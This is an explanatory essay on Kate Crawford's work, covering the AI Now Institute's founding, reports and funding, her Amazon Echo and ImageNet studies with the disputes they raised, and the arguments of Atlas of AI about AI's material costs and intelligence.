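# Kate Crawford, the AI Now Institute and the dispute over existential risk and present harms

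## Founding the AI Now Institute and leaving it, 2016 to today

Kate Crawford is an Australian researcher who studies how artificial intelligence affects society. She is a professor at the University of Southern California (USC) and wrote the book *Atlas of AI* (2021). In 2017 she founded the AI Now Institute in New York with Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google. She is known in debates about AI risk because she has spent a decade drawing attention to the damage AI already does, while other researchers warn of catastrophes it may cause later.

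Existential risk, or x-risk, is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most people who worry about it are thinking of systems more capable than today's, though many of them expect such systems soon. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, institutions or the environment. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a British voice-recognition system for detecting immigration fraud, whose errors led to thousands of cancelled visas and to mistaken deportations. A person can worry about both existential risk and present harms. The dispute is over which should get money, research time and legislation, and whether talking about one draws attention away from the other.

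Much of Crawford's own work concerns training sets, the collections of examples, often labelled by people, from which machine-learning systems learn. A system that sorts photographs learns from photographs that people have already sorted, and it picks up whatever patterns connect picture to label, including the labellers' mistakes and prejudices.

### From a symposium to an institute

In 2016 Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. She also held a visiting professorship at MIT and a fellowship at New York University (NYU), according to *Kate Crawford*, a profile by the New York research institute Data & Society. Whittaker led Google's Open Research group. That July they chaired a symposium on AI together with two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Economic Council, according to *AI Now 2017 Report*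 (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017). Data & Society listed it for 7 July under the title "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term". The programme was limited to near-term issues in inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare.

The symposium became an annual event, and the institute grew out of it. In October 2017, a month before the official opening, the AI Now Institute (2017) announced its second yearly report in a press release that quoted both founders. Crawford acknowledged that AI "promises to help address some of the biggest challenges we face", but said they had founded the institute because too little research examined what happens when schools, courts and employers adopt it. Whittaker said that in talk about AI's risks "there is a tendency to focus on the distant future", while critical institutions were already using systems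 that had no agreed testing methods. Her complaint was about where attention goes, and she did not say that the distant dangers were unreal.

NYU celebrated the institute's launch on 15 November 2017. *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, an account by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, lists six partners within the university: the schools of engineering, business, law and education, the Center for Data Science, and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. The founders had also enlisted the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to help find out which communities AI affected most. The advisory board included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court; Sherrilyn Ifill, who headed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund; Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer under Obama; and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork.

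Crawford's remarks for the launch were fairly hopeful. She spoke of "extraordinary potential upsides", among them lower energy consumption worldwide, help with climate change, and a machine-vision system for decoding ancient languages. The energy claim contrasts with her later work on what AI itself consumes. The risks she named all concerned institutional decisions: who gets insurance, who gets pulled out of line at the airport, who gets out of jail. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. She thought there was still time to influence the design and use of the tools "for good", reformist language that matches the institute's early recommendations.

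### The reports of 2017, 2018 and 2019

The first of the ten recommendations by Campolo and colleagues, including Whittaker and Crawford, drew the most notice. They wrote that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems", meaning systems whose workings outsiders cannot examine. The recommendation covered models that agencies bought from vendors as well as ones they built themselves. The next lines set a minimum condition that such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review, so an agency that allowed this could presumably keep using them.

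The reasoning came from due process, the principle that people judged by the state are entitled to know the grounds and to contest them. Crawford asked for "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions", in a passage the institute reproduces under the title *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*. She answered the objection that vendors' code is a trade secret by saying that an agency can disclose how a system works and how well it performs without publishing the code.

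The AI Now Institute's press release cites two cases in which outsiders or researchers had to look for a system's faults, which shows why inspection mattered to the institute. Journalists at ProPublica had found that an algorithm courts used to predict reoffending was biased against African Americans. A study at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had found that an AI system for triaging pneumonia patients missed a major risk factor for severe complications.

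Agencies did not stop, and a year later, in 2018, Whittaker and colleagues reported that governments around the world were rapidly buying automated decision systems, many of them untested, and that people often had no good way to challenge the errors. They therefore went further, recommending that vendors selling to government waive trade secrecy wherever it prevented a full audit. They also wanted buyers to be able to trace the "full stack supply chain" of an AI system, from the origins of its training data to the energy and low-paid labour behind it. *Anatomy of an AI System*, a study the institute published jointly that year, applies the same idea.

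The first recommendation of the 2018 report bears more directly on the dispute over existential risk. Whittaker and colleagues wanted governments to regulate AI by strengthening the agencies that already oversee particular fields, using the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model. They argued that "a national AI safety body" would struggle to acquire the expertise each field needs, because what goes wrong with an algorithm in a hospital has little to do with what goes wrong in a welfare office. This argument is strong for the systems of 2018 but weaker for the general-purpose models that came later, which one company sells in every field and no single field's regulator oversees in full. Governments have since moved partly towards national bodies. Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute in late 2023, though neither had the power to regulate.

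The institute's position on emotion recognition hardened within a year. Its reports use the term "affect recognition" for software that claims to read personality, feelings or mental health from images of a face. In 2018 the institute wrote: "Facial recognition and affect recognition need stringent regulation to protect the public interest." *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) had sixteen authors, with Crawford listed first. Its opening recommendation, in the text the institute licensed for reprinting, was: "Regulators should ban the use of affect recognition in important decisions". The report named job interviews and hiring, insurance prices, the assessment of patients' pain, and pupils' performance at school. It also recommended that companies voluntarily stop deploying the technology until a ban came.

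The case for the ban rested on the claim that emotion recognition software does not measure what its sellers say it measures. If that is right, better training data will not fix it, and a rule requiring "unbiased" emotion recognition would only certify software that does not work. AI Now was inconsistent about how settled the science was. In 2018 it wrote in one place that robust evidence was lacking and in another referred to "debunked pseudoscience". In 2019 it used the word "contested" for the technology's foundations in the recommendation, but wrote in the summary that there was no sound basis at all. The milder wording is enough to support a ban in high-stakes decisions, because an employer who rejects someone based on a contested measurement already owes that person an explanation.

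This recommendation has had more success than most. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers two of the uses on the 2019 list, but not insurance pricing or pain assessment. Many other people had campaigned for such a rule, so the overlap does not show that the institute caused it.

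The same caution applies to facial recognition. In 2019 the AI Now Institute called on governments and businesses to stop using it in surveillance, policing, education and employment until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules existed. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, all passed bans that year, but the institute's report came out in December and described a wave of local resistance that was already under way.

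### Crawford's departure

Crawford was still co-director in 2018 or later, according to Stanford HAI's *Kate Crawford*, a profile by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. HKW's *Kate Crawford*, an undated biography from a Berlin arts centre, adds that she was a Distinguished Research Professor at NYU while also working for Microsoft. In March 2021, she became research professor of communication and science and technology studies at USC's Annenberg school. USC Annenberg's announcement called her a co-founder of AI Now and mentioned no current post at the institute, but listed her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research, a visiting chair at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and an honorary professor at the University of Sydney.

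In November 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission took on three people from the AI Now Institute as advisers, Whittaker and the institute's two later heads, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The institute has operated independently of NYU since mid-2022 and is now its own non-profit. Its team page of November 2026 lists Kak and Myers West as co-executive directors and Whittaker, who is president of the messaging service Signal, as chief advisor. Crawford does not appear on that page or on the one from a year earlier.

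Her departure date is harder to establish. The only dated statement comes from InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a right-leaning watchdog of advocacy groups, which describes her as "no longer actively affiliated" as of June 2024. That places her departure between the 2019 report and June 2024. Her move to California in 2021 is an obvious candidate, but people do keep a role at one university after taking a post at another. A search found no announcement by Crawford or the institute, and the reasons for her departure are not public. Since she has left, the institute's recent statements, including those on extinction risk, are not evidence of what she thinks.

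### Who paid for the early work

Both founders worked for large technology companies when they set up an institute to study the technology those companies sell. Whittaker spent over a decade at Google. Crawford stayed at Microsoft Research throughout her time as co-director and for years afterwards.

The companies also gave money. The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, describes AI Now as partly funded by Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. InfluenceWatch, drawing on the institute's website, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among past funders, along with foundations such as MacArthur, Sloan and Robert Wood Johnson. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute*, an entry in a directory of civic technology projects, lists $1.5 million dated 2017 from Luminate, a foundation set up by the eBay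 founder Pierre Omidyar. The funding is listed twice, perhaps for a single grant. None of these sources gives the size of the corporate gifts, so they don't show how much of the early work the companies paid for.

The essay in The Intercept uses AI Now as one of several examples in a broader argument about industry-funded research. The writer argued that companies accept voluntary principles and mild laws requiring technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, but fight laws that restrict or forbid a product. By paying for academic work on "ethical AI", the writer argued, companies filled the debate with talk of adjustments and kept bans out of it. The writer had seen this happen at the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded body whose draft advice to California treated jail-or-release algorithms as something better data could fix. The essay cites AI Now's funding and Crawford's employer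 but describes no comparable episode at the institute.

The institute's recommendations allow a rough check of the charge. Those of 2017 fit it to some degree. The institute addressed only the first to public agencies. In three others it asked companies to test for bias before release, monitor their products afterwards or hire experts from other disciplines. In the remaining six it called for more research, standards on datasets and auditing, figures on diversity in the field, and ethical codes backed by oversight. It did not ask for a ban in any of those nine. By 2019, it was calling on regulators, governments, states or lawmakers to act in six of its twelve recommendations, and in the first two it asked for a ban and a moratorium. Microsoft was then lobbying for a milder facial-recognition law in Washington state, as The Intercept itself reports. Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, was therefore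 listed first on a report that called for measures her employer was lobbying against. The report also named Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies pursuing major military and surveillance contracts. If the money was meant to prevent calls for bans, it failed in this case. The reports cannot show whether researchers avoided proposing some projects because a funder would have disliked them.

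The AI Now Institute today takes no corporate money because, it says, it aims to hold the technology industry to account. It also says that it does not let funders "past or present" dictate what it studies or influence what it finds, and it cites its publications as proof. Its 2019 publications support that claim better than those from 2017. However, in June 2024 InfluenceWatch listed two backers tied to technology fortunes, Luminate and the Omidyar Network.

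Whittaker foresaw part of this separation. After Google forced out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in late 2020, she predicted "a clearer split" between research at places like AI Now and research inside technology companies. The institute quotes her in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Crawford continued to work at both a technology company and a university. Her speaker biography for the technology trade fair MWC Barcelona, *Kate Crawford*, lists her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research. It dates from 2025 or later, because it mentions a prize she won at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. The 2026 biography on her website mentions Microsoft only as the home of a research group she co-founded, and it is unclear whether she still works there.

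## Two studies of how AI is made, 2018 and 2019

While co-directing the AI Now Institute, Crawford wrote two studies with collaborators from the arts. The first follows a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from the mining of its materials to its disposal. The second examines training sets of photographs, especially those of people. Both concern harm done in making AI, so neither depends on predicting what AI will be able to do.

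### The map of an Amazon Echo

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) is a map of what it takes to build, run and dispose of one Amazon Echo, with an accompanying essay in 21 parts. Vladan Joler is a professor at the arts academy of the University of Novi Sad in Serbia and leads SHARE Lab, a group that investigates hidden technical systems. London's Victoria and Albert Museum first showed the map in September 2018, according to its catalogue entry for the work.

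The map runs from left to right, starting and ending with the Earth's crust. Miners dig up ore, smelters turn it into metal, and factories make the metal into components and then into an Echo, which ships and trucks carry to the customer. On the right, waste pickers and dismantlers take the discarded device apart, and what nobody can reuse goes to landfill.

The top of the map shows a person asking the Echo a question. The question passes through the home router and the internet to Amazon's data centres, where the software behind the voice assistant Alexa turns speech into text, interprets the request and sends back an answer. The bottom shows the stock of human knowledge and behaviour from which such software learns, including books, photographs, maps and medical records. Crawford and Joler regard this reliance on human-made material as a key difference between AI and other consumer technology.

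Crawford and Joler represent each stage of production with a small triangle, adapted from Karl Marx, whose corners are labour, a resource and a product. Workers apply their labour to the resource to make the product, which becomes the resource of the next stage. Ore, for example, is the miner's product and the smelter's raw material. Each stage also yields a profit for its owner. Crawford and Joler compare the whole to a Sierpinski triangle, a figure built from smaller copies of itself, because the finished Echo contains all the earlier stages. They place Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, at the top of the largest triangle.

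"Anatomy of an AI System" describes the Echo's user as a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product at once. The user is a consumer because they bought the device, a resource because Amazon collects and keeps their voice commands, and a worker because their reactions help to train the system. If someone repeats or rewords a question, the answer probably failed, and if they then play the song or buy the item, it probably worked. The essay never explains why the user is a product, though its map lists "object of analysis and targeting" among the user's roles. Calling the user a worker is a stretch, since nobody hired them and the effort is tiny, but the feedback is valuable to Amazon, and users have little say over what Amazon does with it.

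### A miner's dollar and Bezos's $275 million

In the essay, Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International's finding that cobalt miners in the Congo earned about one dollar a day, and that some were children as young as seven. Bezos made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018, according to the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. A miner earning a dollar a day and working every day would need about 753,000 years to make what Bezos made in one day. Crawford and Joler give the figure as more than 700,000 years.

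The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. The dollar a day is a wage, while Bloomberg's index tracks net worth, so most of the $275 million was a rise in the value of Amazon shares, which can also fall. The map's scale of monthly pay, which tops out at $16,200, gives a fairer comparison because everyone on it is paid for their work. A miner on a dollar a day earns about $30 a month, so the gap is still enormous, at roughly 540 to one.

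The comparison is much weaker as evidence about AI. Crawford and Joler themselves report that Congolese cobalt goes into the batteries of 16 multinational brands, and that a Tesla needs about seven kilograms of lithium while a smartphone needs less than eight grams. The Echo plugs into the wall, although it also has a mobile battery base. Most of this mining would go on even if Amazon had never built Alexa. Crawford and Joler show that an AI product depends on a very unequal economy, but they do not estimate how much damage AI adds.

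Crawford and Joler concede, with good evidence, that a full accounting is "almost impossible". Intel, which has more than 19,000 suppliers, took over four years to make sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Amazon's cloud business published almost nothing about its energy use. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford returned to what AI itself consumes and made extraction her general thesis.

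Some of the essay's supporting details are less reliable. As an earlier example of communications technology stripping forests, it cites gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated Victorian telegraph cables. It says that each tree yielded 300 grams and that one ton took about 900,000 trees, but at that yield a ton takes about 3,300. The first transatlantic cable used 250 tons, or about 830,000 trees, so the authors probably gave the figure for the whole cable as the figure for a single ton. The essay also describes an Amazon patent for a metal cage that would carry a worker around a warehouse, but it gives no instance of anyone working in one.

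### Training sets in three layers

The second study deals with data, the part of the map most specific to AI. Crawford did it with Trevor Paglen, an American artist who often works on surveillance. In September 2019 they opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition of the photographs used to train computer vision, at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan. A week later they set out the argument behind it in *Excavating AI*. They had spent two years looking at hundreds of image collections, a method they called an archaeology of datasets.

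Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers. The taxonomy is the scheme of categories and how they nest. A class is one category, such as "apple". A labelled image is one photograph that somebody has filed under that class. The two argue that there is politics in every layer, because at each one somebody has decided what exists and what it looks like.

Their first example is JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), a set of photographs of ten women making seven expressions. They describe its implied taxonomy as facial expressions that depict the emotions of Japanese women. The classes are happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear, anger and neutral. Each class contains individual photographs, such as one of a woman labelled "anger". The taxonomy assumes that a photograph of a face can show an emotion, and the classes assume that these six emotions are the important ones.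 The label assumes that the woman is angry, though she is acting angry in a laboratory.

ImageNet is much larger, with over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Its taxonomy comes from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton began in the 1980s. WordNet arranges words in a hierarchy, so a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. Crawford and Paglen found 2,833 categories under "Person". Some, like "trumpeter", name something visible in a photograph. Others were "debtor", "failure", "bad person" and "kleptomaniac", along with many racist and misogynistic slurs. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" had separate categories, although the difference isn't visible in a person's face. A picture of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser", and one of a young woman lying on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac".

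These labels were by-products of the way ImageNet was built, which *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, two of ImageNet's creators, co-wrote the paper. The ImageNet team had entered each WordNet noun into image search engines and paid online workers to click on the pictures that matched. People asked whether a picture shows a certain thing tend to say yes. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume.

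Most ImageNet research used a subset of 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition, which left out these labels. Only three of the 1,000 were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers mainly used ImageNet to recognise objects, but say the rest of the dataset was on the public internet for a decade and hardly anyone in the field discussed it.

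### ImageNet Roulette

To make the labels visible, Paglen's studio built ImageNet Roulette, a website that classified visitors' photographs. The developer, Leif Ryge, trained an image classifier only on ImageNet's "Person" pictures and their labels, leaving out proper nouns. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a separate program detected any faces and passed them to the classifier, which assigned each one a label. The site then returned the photograph with a box around each face and its label attached. If the program found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

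The site went viral in September 2019. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, reported that it labelled an editor at The Verge a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", and labelled people of colour with racist slurs. One Black user wrote that the site gave them only racial labels whatever they uploaded, although the possible labels also included "doctor" and "parent".

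Crawford and Paglen say that they intended such results. The site showed what a model learns from these categories alone, and a developer would have had to choose to train one that way. It is therefore not evidence that any police force or employer was using a system that called people kleptomaniacs. But it let people see how a machine might classify them, which they can rarely do with the systems that employers and governments buy.

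### Why relabelling would not make the data neutral

Crawford and Paglen reject the idea that deleting the slurs and balancing the photographs by skin colour and sex would "fix" a training set, because they think the problem lies in the assumptions behind it. Its makers must suppose that a concept such as "loser" is real and stable, that pictures correspond to it in a fixed way, and that the people it covers share visible features that statistics can detect. If those assumptions are false, deleting the slurs still leaves labels such as "debtor", and balancing the photographs only applies them evenly across groups. Somebody must also still choose the categories, and Crawford and Paglen see no neutral position from which to do so.

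The argument is convincing for labels about character and morals. It is weaker for labels that describe what is in the picture, and Crawford and Paglen themselves call "apple" reasonably uncontroversial. "Scuba diver" is closer to "apple" than to "kleptomaniac". Even if no set of labels is neutral, some labels are much worse than others, and a team can remove the worst.

Much of the second half of the essay concerns datasets of faces. UTKFace, from the University of Tennessee, has over 20,000 photographs labelled by age, by one of two genders and by one of five races, a scheme that Crawford and Paglen compare to the official classifications of apartheid South Africa. IBM built Diversity in Faces after critics showed that its software often failed on darker skin. The company took nearly a million photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them, and measured skull shape and facial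 symmetry as well as skin colour. Crawford and Paglen liken this to the work of nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to rank races. IBM said it wanted the software to work for everyone, so the comparison fits its measurements better than its motive. Their stronger objection is that software that recognises every group equally well is also a more efficient tool of surveillance.

Researchers built a third dataset to teach drones to spot violence in crowds. They asked 25 volunteers to mime punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling, and collected 2,000 images. They included no harmless actions that look violent, such as a hug that resembles a hold, and did not publish the system's false alarm rate. The lead researcher planned to fly the system over two festivals.

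By then, institutions were taking face datasets offline. Duke University withdrew surveillance footage of its students, and Microsoft, Crawford's employer, withdrew some ten million photographs of about 100,000 people. Crawford and Paglen thought that removal protected privacy, but that copies stayed in use and outsiders could no longer check what a working system had learned from. They kept a backup of ImageNet themselves. They left for "further work" the question of how to give researchers access without repeating the original harm.

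### What the ImageNet team removed

On 17 September 2019, five days after *Training Humans* opened, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 images of people. The team had counted 2,832 categories of people. Yang and colleagues first asked 12 graduate students in their department to flag every category whose name was offensive in itself or could offend when applied to somebody, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 categories, 438 as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive, which contained 600,040 images. Removing these left 1,239 categories and 577,244 images.

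The team then asked online workers to rate how easily each remaining word brings a picture to mind, on a scale from one to five. Only 158 categories, containing 133,697 images, scored four or more. About nine in ten of the inoffensive categories also failed, because people could not readily picture them. The team, whose work Crawford and Paglen were criticising, thus gave their criticism strong support. It added that a "safe" label may still be one that nobody can or should infer from a photograph.

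An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how such labels could last so long. They trained a standard network to sort photographs into 143 of the inoffensive categories. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on the categories that are easy to picture and 53 per cent on the others, where guessing would score under one per cent. It did well on "ancient", meaning a person of the ancient world, because the pictures under that word were full of old artefacts. Software can therefore score well just by learning what a search engine returns for a word.

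The dates suggest that the art project did not prompt the audit, although Ruiz's headline implies that it caused the removals. The team took the "Person" images offline in January 2019, months before the site went viral. In their announcement, Yang and colleagues wrote that their project had begun on 1 September 2018 and that they had "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" it on their own. The two groups knew of each other, since Crawford and Paglen's acknowledgements thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* credits the site with bringing "increased attention to these concerns". The site may have affected when the team went public, by which time the audit was a year old.

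Crawford and Paglen applauded the announcement as a "first step" but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems. They said ImageNet Roulette had achieved its aims and took it offline on 27 September. Paglen writes in *ImageNet Roulette* that the work now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries. The ImageNet team eventually went well beyond its announcement. According to ImageNet's website, the team removed 2,702 categories of people, which would leave about 130. It left the 1,000 competition categories unchanged but also made a version of them with the faces blurred.

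### The objections of a JAFFE author

The sharpest criticism of *Excavating AI* came from Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba and is now a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, sympathised with the authors' aims but accused them of an ethical double standard. The women in JAFFE had agreed to the use of their faces in non-commercial scientific research. Nobody asked them before *Training Humans* showed more than a hundred of the photographs to paying visitors, or before a second show, *Making Faces*, displayed them at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. One woman's face was also the icon of the essay's website, so it appeared whenever somebody shared the link.

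Photographs of the displays taken by visitors and the press spread online. Lyons found one for sale at Getty Images that clearly showed a JAFFE volunteer's face. He told the woman, who was "shocked and dismayed". It took days of emails and calls to get that one picture taken down.

Crawford had said in an interview about the exhibition that anyone who saw their own face, or one they knew, could have it removed, and called this "a freedom and a sense of agency" that people do not normally have. Lyons answered that consent means nothing unless it is given beforehand. The Fondazione Prada maintained in a letter that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. Lyons has the stronger argument. A woman in Japan could hardly ask for the removal of a picture she did not know was hanging in Milan, and Crawford and Paglen had themselves criticised IBM for using the photographs of "unsuspecting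 people".

The other charge concerns accuracy. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was intended to help machines recognise emotions. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, replied that the team had made the dataset in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of how the brain represents faces with human observers' judgements. Sixty Japanese women rated each picture for all six emotion words, and the photographs came with a written warning that expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion". Another researcher later suggested using the pictures to train a neural network, and JAFFE became a common benchmark. Lyons called the essay's list of JAFFE's "implicit assertions" a straw man.

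Lyons is plainly right about the purpose of the dataset, and the essay was careless with the example that introduces its method. Its broader argument holds up better, partly because JAFFE's own data support Crawford and Paglen's doubt that faces reveal emotions in a uniform way. Observers gave "fear" the highest rating for the fear poses only a quarter of the time. In a later study, 82 per cent of Japanese participants but only 34 per cent of Americans recognised one of the anger poses as anger. Lyons also allows that users who had not read the documentation might take the labels at face value, and he had warned in 2007 that sorting these pictures was not the same as recognising emotion. The criticism therefore applies to those users rather than to the dataset's makers.

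A search found no direct published answer to Lyons from Crawford and Paglen. The journal *AI & Society* published their essay, *Excavating AI*, in June 2021, and that version now carries a note that the editor-in-chief removed its first figure over copyright and consent concerns. In *Correction to: Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2021) add that the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose was also removed. Their own clarifications in that notice deal with captions and credits and do not mention the exhibitions. The version on the essay's website still contains the JAFFE sentence.

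## Atlas of AI and the costs of computation, 2021 to 2026

The Echo map followed one device from mine to landfill. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) applied the same approach to the whole industry. She describes the industry as extracting minerals and energy from the earth, labour from workers and data from the public. She argues that large AI systems take so much capital to build that they end up serving "existing dominant interests", and she therefore calls AI "a registry of power".

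### Lithium, warehouses, skulls and drones

The chapter on the earth opens at Silver Peak, a Nevada town of about 125 people beside what was then the only working lithium mine in the United States. The mine pumps brine into open ponds, where the water evaporates and leaves lithium for batteries. Crawford also describes an artificial lake of toxic black mud at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, which holds the waste from processing rare earths, metals that go into speakers, hard drives and electric motors. Mining has only ever been profitable, she argues, because other people bear its costs. (She also repeats the Echo essay's mistake about gutta-percha.)

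For the chapter on labour, Crawford visited an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, where people worked ten-hour shifts with only 15 minutes allowed off task. Many wore knee braces or wrist guards, and vending machines stocked painkillers. Workers were under pressure to meet "the rate", the speed at which each of them had to pick and pack. Abdi Muse, an organiser in Minneapolis, told her that workers who fell below it three times lost their jobs. When protests brought Amazon into talks, its representatives would discuss anything except the rate. "The rate is our business model", Muse recalled them saying. Crawford asks how employers come to treat people like robots, rather than whether robots will replace people.

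The chapter on data includes a story that Crawford retold in a 2024 lecture, transcribed by State Library Victoria (2024). In the early 1970s, IBM's speech-recognition researchers gave up teaching computers grammar and began counting how often words appear next to one another. This took far more text than they had. IBM's technical manuals did not sound like people talking, so the team used testimony from a 13-year antitrust case against IBM with about a thousand witnesses. One of the researchers, Robert Mercer, said that "there's no data like more data". Crawford sees this as the start of AI's turn to statistics, in which researchers relied on the quantity of words rather than their meaning.

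The chapter on classification extends the argument of *Excavating AI* to the nineteenth century. Samuel Morton, an American physician, collected more than a thousand human skulls, filled them with lead shot to measure their volume, and ranked five "races" by the results. Crawford argues that the whole project should have been rejected, because better measurements would only have given a racist theory neater support. She thinks the same of efforts to make AI classification fair by correcting skewed data. Her account of Morton relies on the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who accused Morton of unconsciously distorting his numbers. Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured hundreds of the skulls for *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011) and found Morton's figures mostly accurate. Their finding contradicts part of Crawford's account but supports her argument, because the ranking was false even though the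 measurements were mostly accurate.

The chapter on affect covers emotion recognition, which the AI Now Institute wanted to ban from important decisions. Cugurullo, a scholar at Trinity College Dublin who reviewed the book in 2022, highlights its main point, that many of the datasets behind this software show actors simulating emotions. A company that uses such software to screen job applicants is comparing real faces with acted ones. Crawford does not ask whether human interviewers do any better, which an employer choosing between the two would need to know.

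In the chapter on the state, Crawford describes how Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven and dropped the work after its employees protested. She notes that Anduril, a weapons start-up, then took it on. She argues that much of AI began as military technology for finding and eliminating threats, and that police forces, schools and employers have inherited this way of looking at people.

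The conclusion of *Atlas of AI* is about power in general. Crawford and Alexander Campolo, a co-author of AI Now's 2017 report, had coined the term "enchanted determinism" for a habit of seeing AI as both magical and more accurate than people. In this view, even AI's engineers cannot fully explain it, yet its predictions seem certain. Anyone who believes both things will struggle to say how a government could control AI.

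The book calls for a "renewed politics of refusal", a phrase that Jansen and Pooley quote in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, their joint review of Crawford and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. They call Crawford the "more radical" of the two, since Pasquale wants laws that keep AI under professional control while she doubts that codes of ethics achieve much. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2021), she said she hoped that campaigners for climate justice, labour rights and data protection would recognise their common cause. These sources don't specify which systems people should refuse, beyond clear cases like emotion recognition. Her 2024 lecture was more specific. She backed strong regulation, called the EU's AI Act "as light as it gets", and pointed to the Hollywood writers and actors, who had gone on strike and won contract limits on AI, as an example to follow.

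### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

The book's best-known line is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The two halves need different evidence.

Crawford told MIT Technology Review that AI is not artificial, because it comes from the earth's crust, human labor, and everything people write, say and photograph. Her facts are right, and they usefully correct the impression, given by terms like "the cloud", that AI has no physical basis. But "artificial" ordinarily means made by people, and an artificial hip is still artificial even though its titanium comes from the ground. She has shown that AI is material. Few of her opponents would deny this, though many used to leave it out of their discussions.

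The half about intelligence is more contentious. In the book, Crawford writes that AI systems cannot discern anything without extensive training or predefined rules. That is true, and it would also be true of a very capable system. In the interview she went further, describing AI as "statistical analysis at scale" that has as many problems as its data. She still held this view in March 2026, when she spoke about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction) at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026) reports in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* that she called them "statistical probability at scale" and "completely different" from human intelligence.

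Eight months later, on 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

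The proof is consistent with Crawford's description, since a language model computes probabilities for the next word whether it is writing nonsense or a theorem. But her description is of how the model works, and it puts no obvious limit on what the model can do. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so in this case the system was not confined to what people had already put in its data. In her 2024 lecture, Crawford had also passed on a view then circulating in Silicon Valley that next-word prediction had "kind of topped out". She said she expected the wave of error-prone chatbots to die down, a forecast that has not held up.

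*Atlas of AI* opens with a story that fits the evidence better. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic until investigators found that he was reading his questioners' posture and breathing. He lost his abilities when they stood too far away. AI researchers tell the story as a warning against being fooled, but according to MIT Technology Review, Crawford's moral is that people failed to recognise the remarkable things Hans was doing as intelligence. Claude passes the investigators' test in this instance, because nobody knew the answer and so nobody could have given it away. If a horse deserves credit for abilities unlike a mathematician's, a machine that finds proofs by unfamiliar means presumably does too. In Barcelona, Crawford advised people to stop comparing agents with humans and to track what agents do. That advice is sensible, and it applies equally if agents turn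 out to be very capable.

Crawford's thesis about power rests on who can afford to build AI and what they build it for, not on her claim about intelligence. Better AI makes her worry about concentrated power more serious, because owners gain more from systems that work well. The claim about intelligence matters more to her arguments that a product does not work, such as the one against emotion recognition, and those arguments depend on tests of each product.

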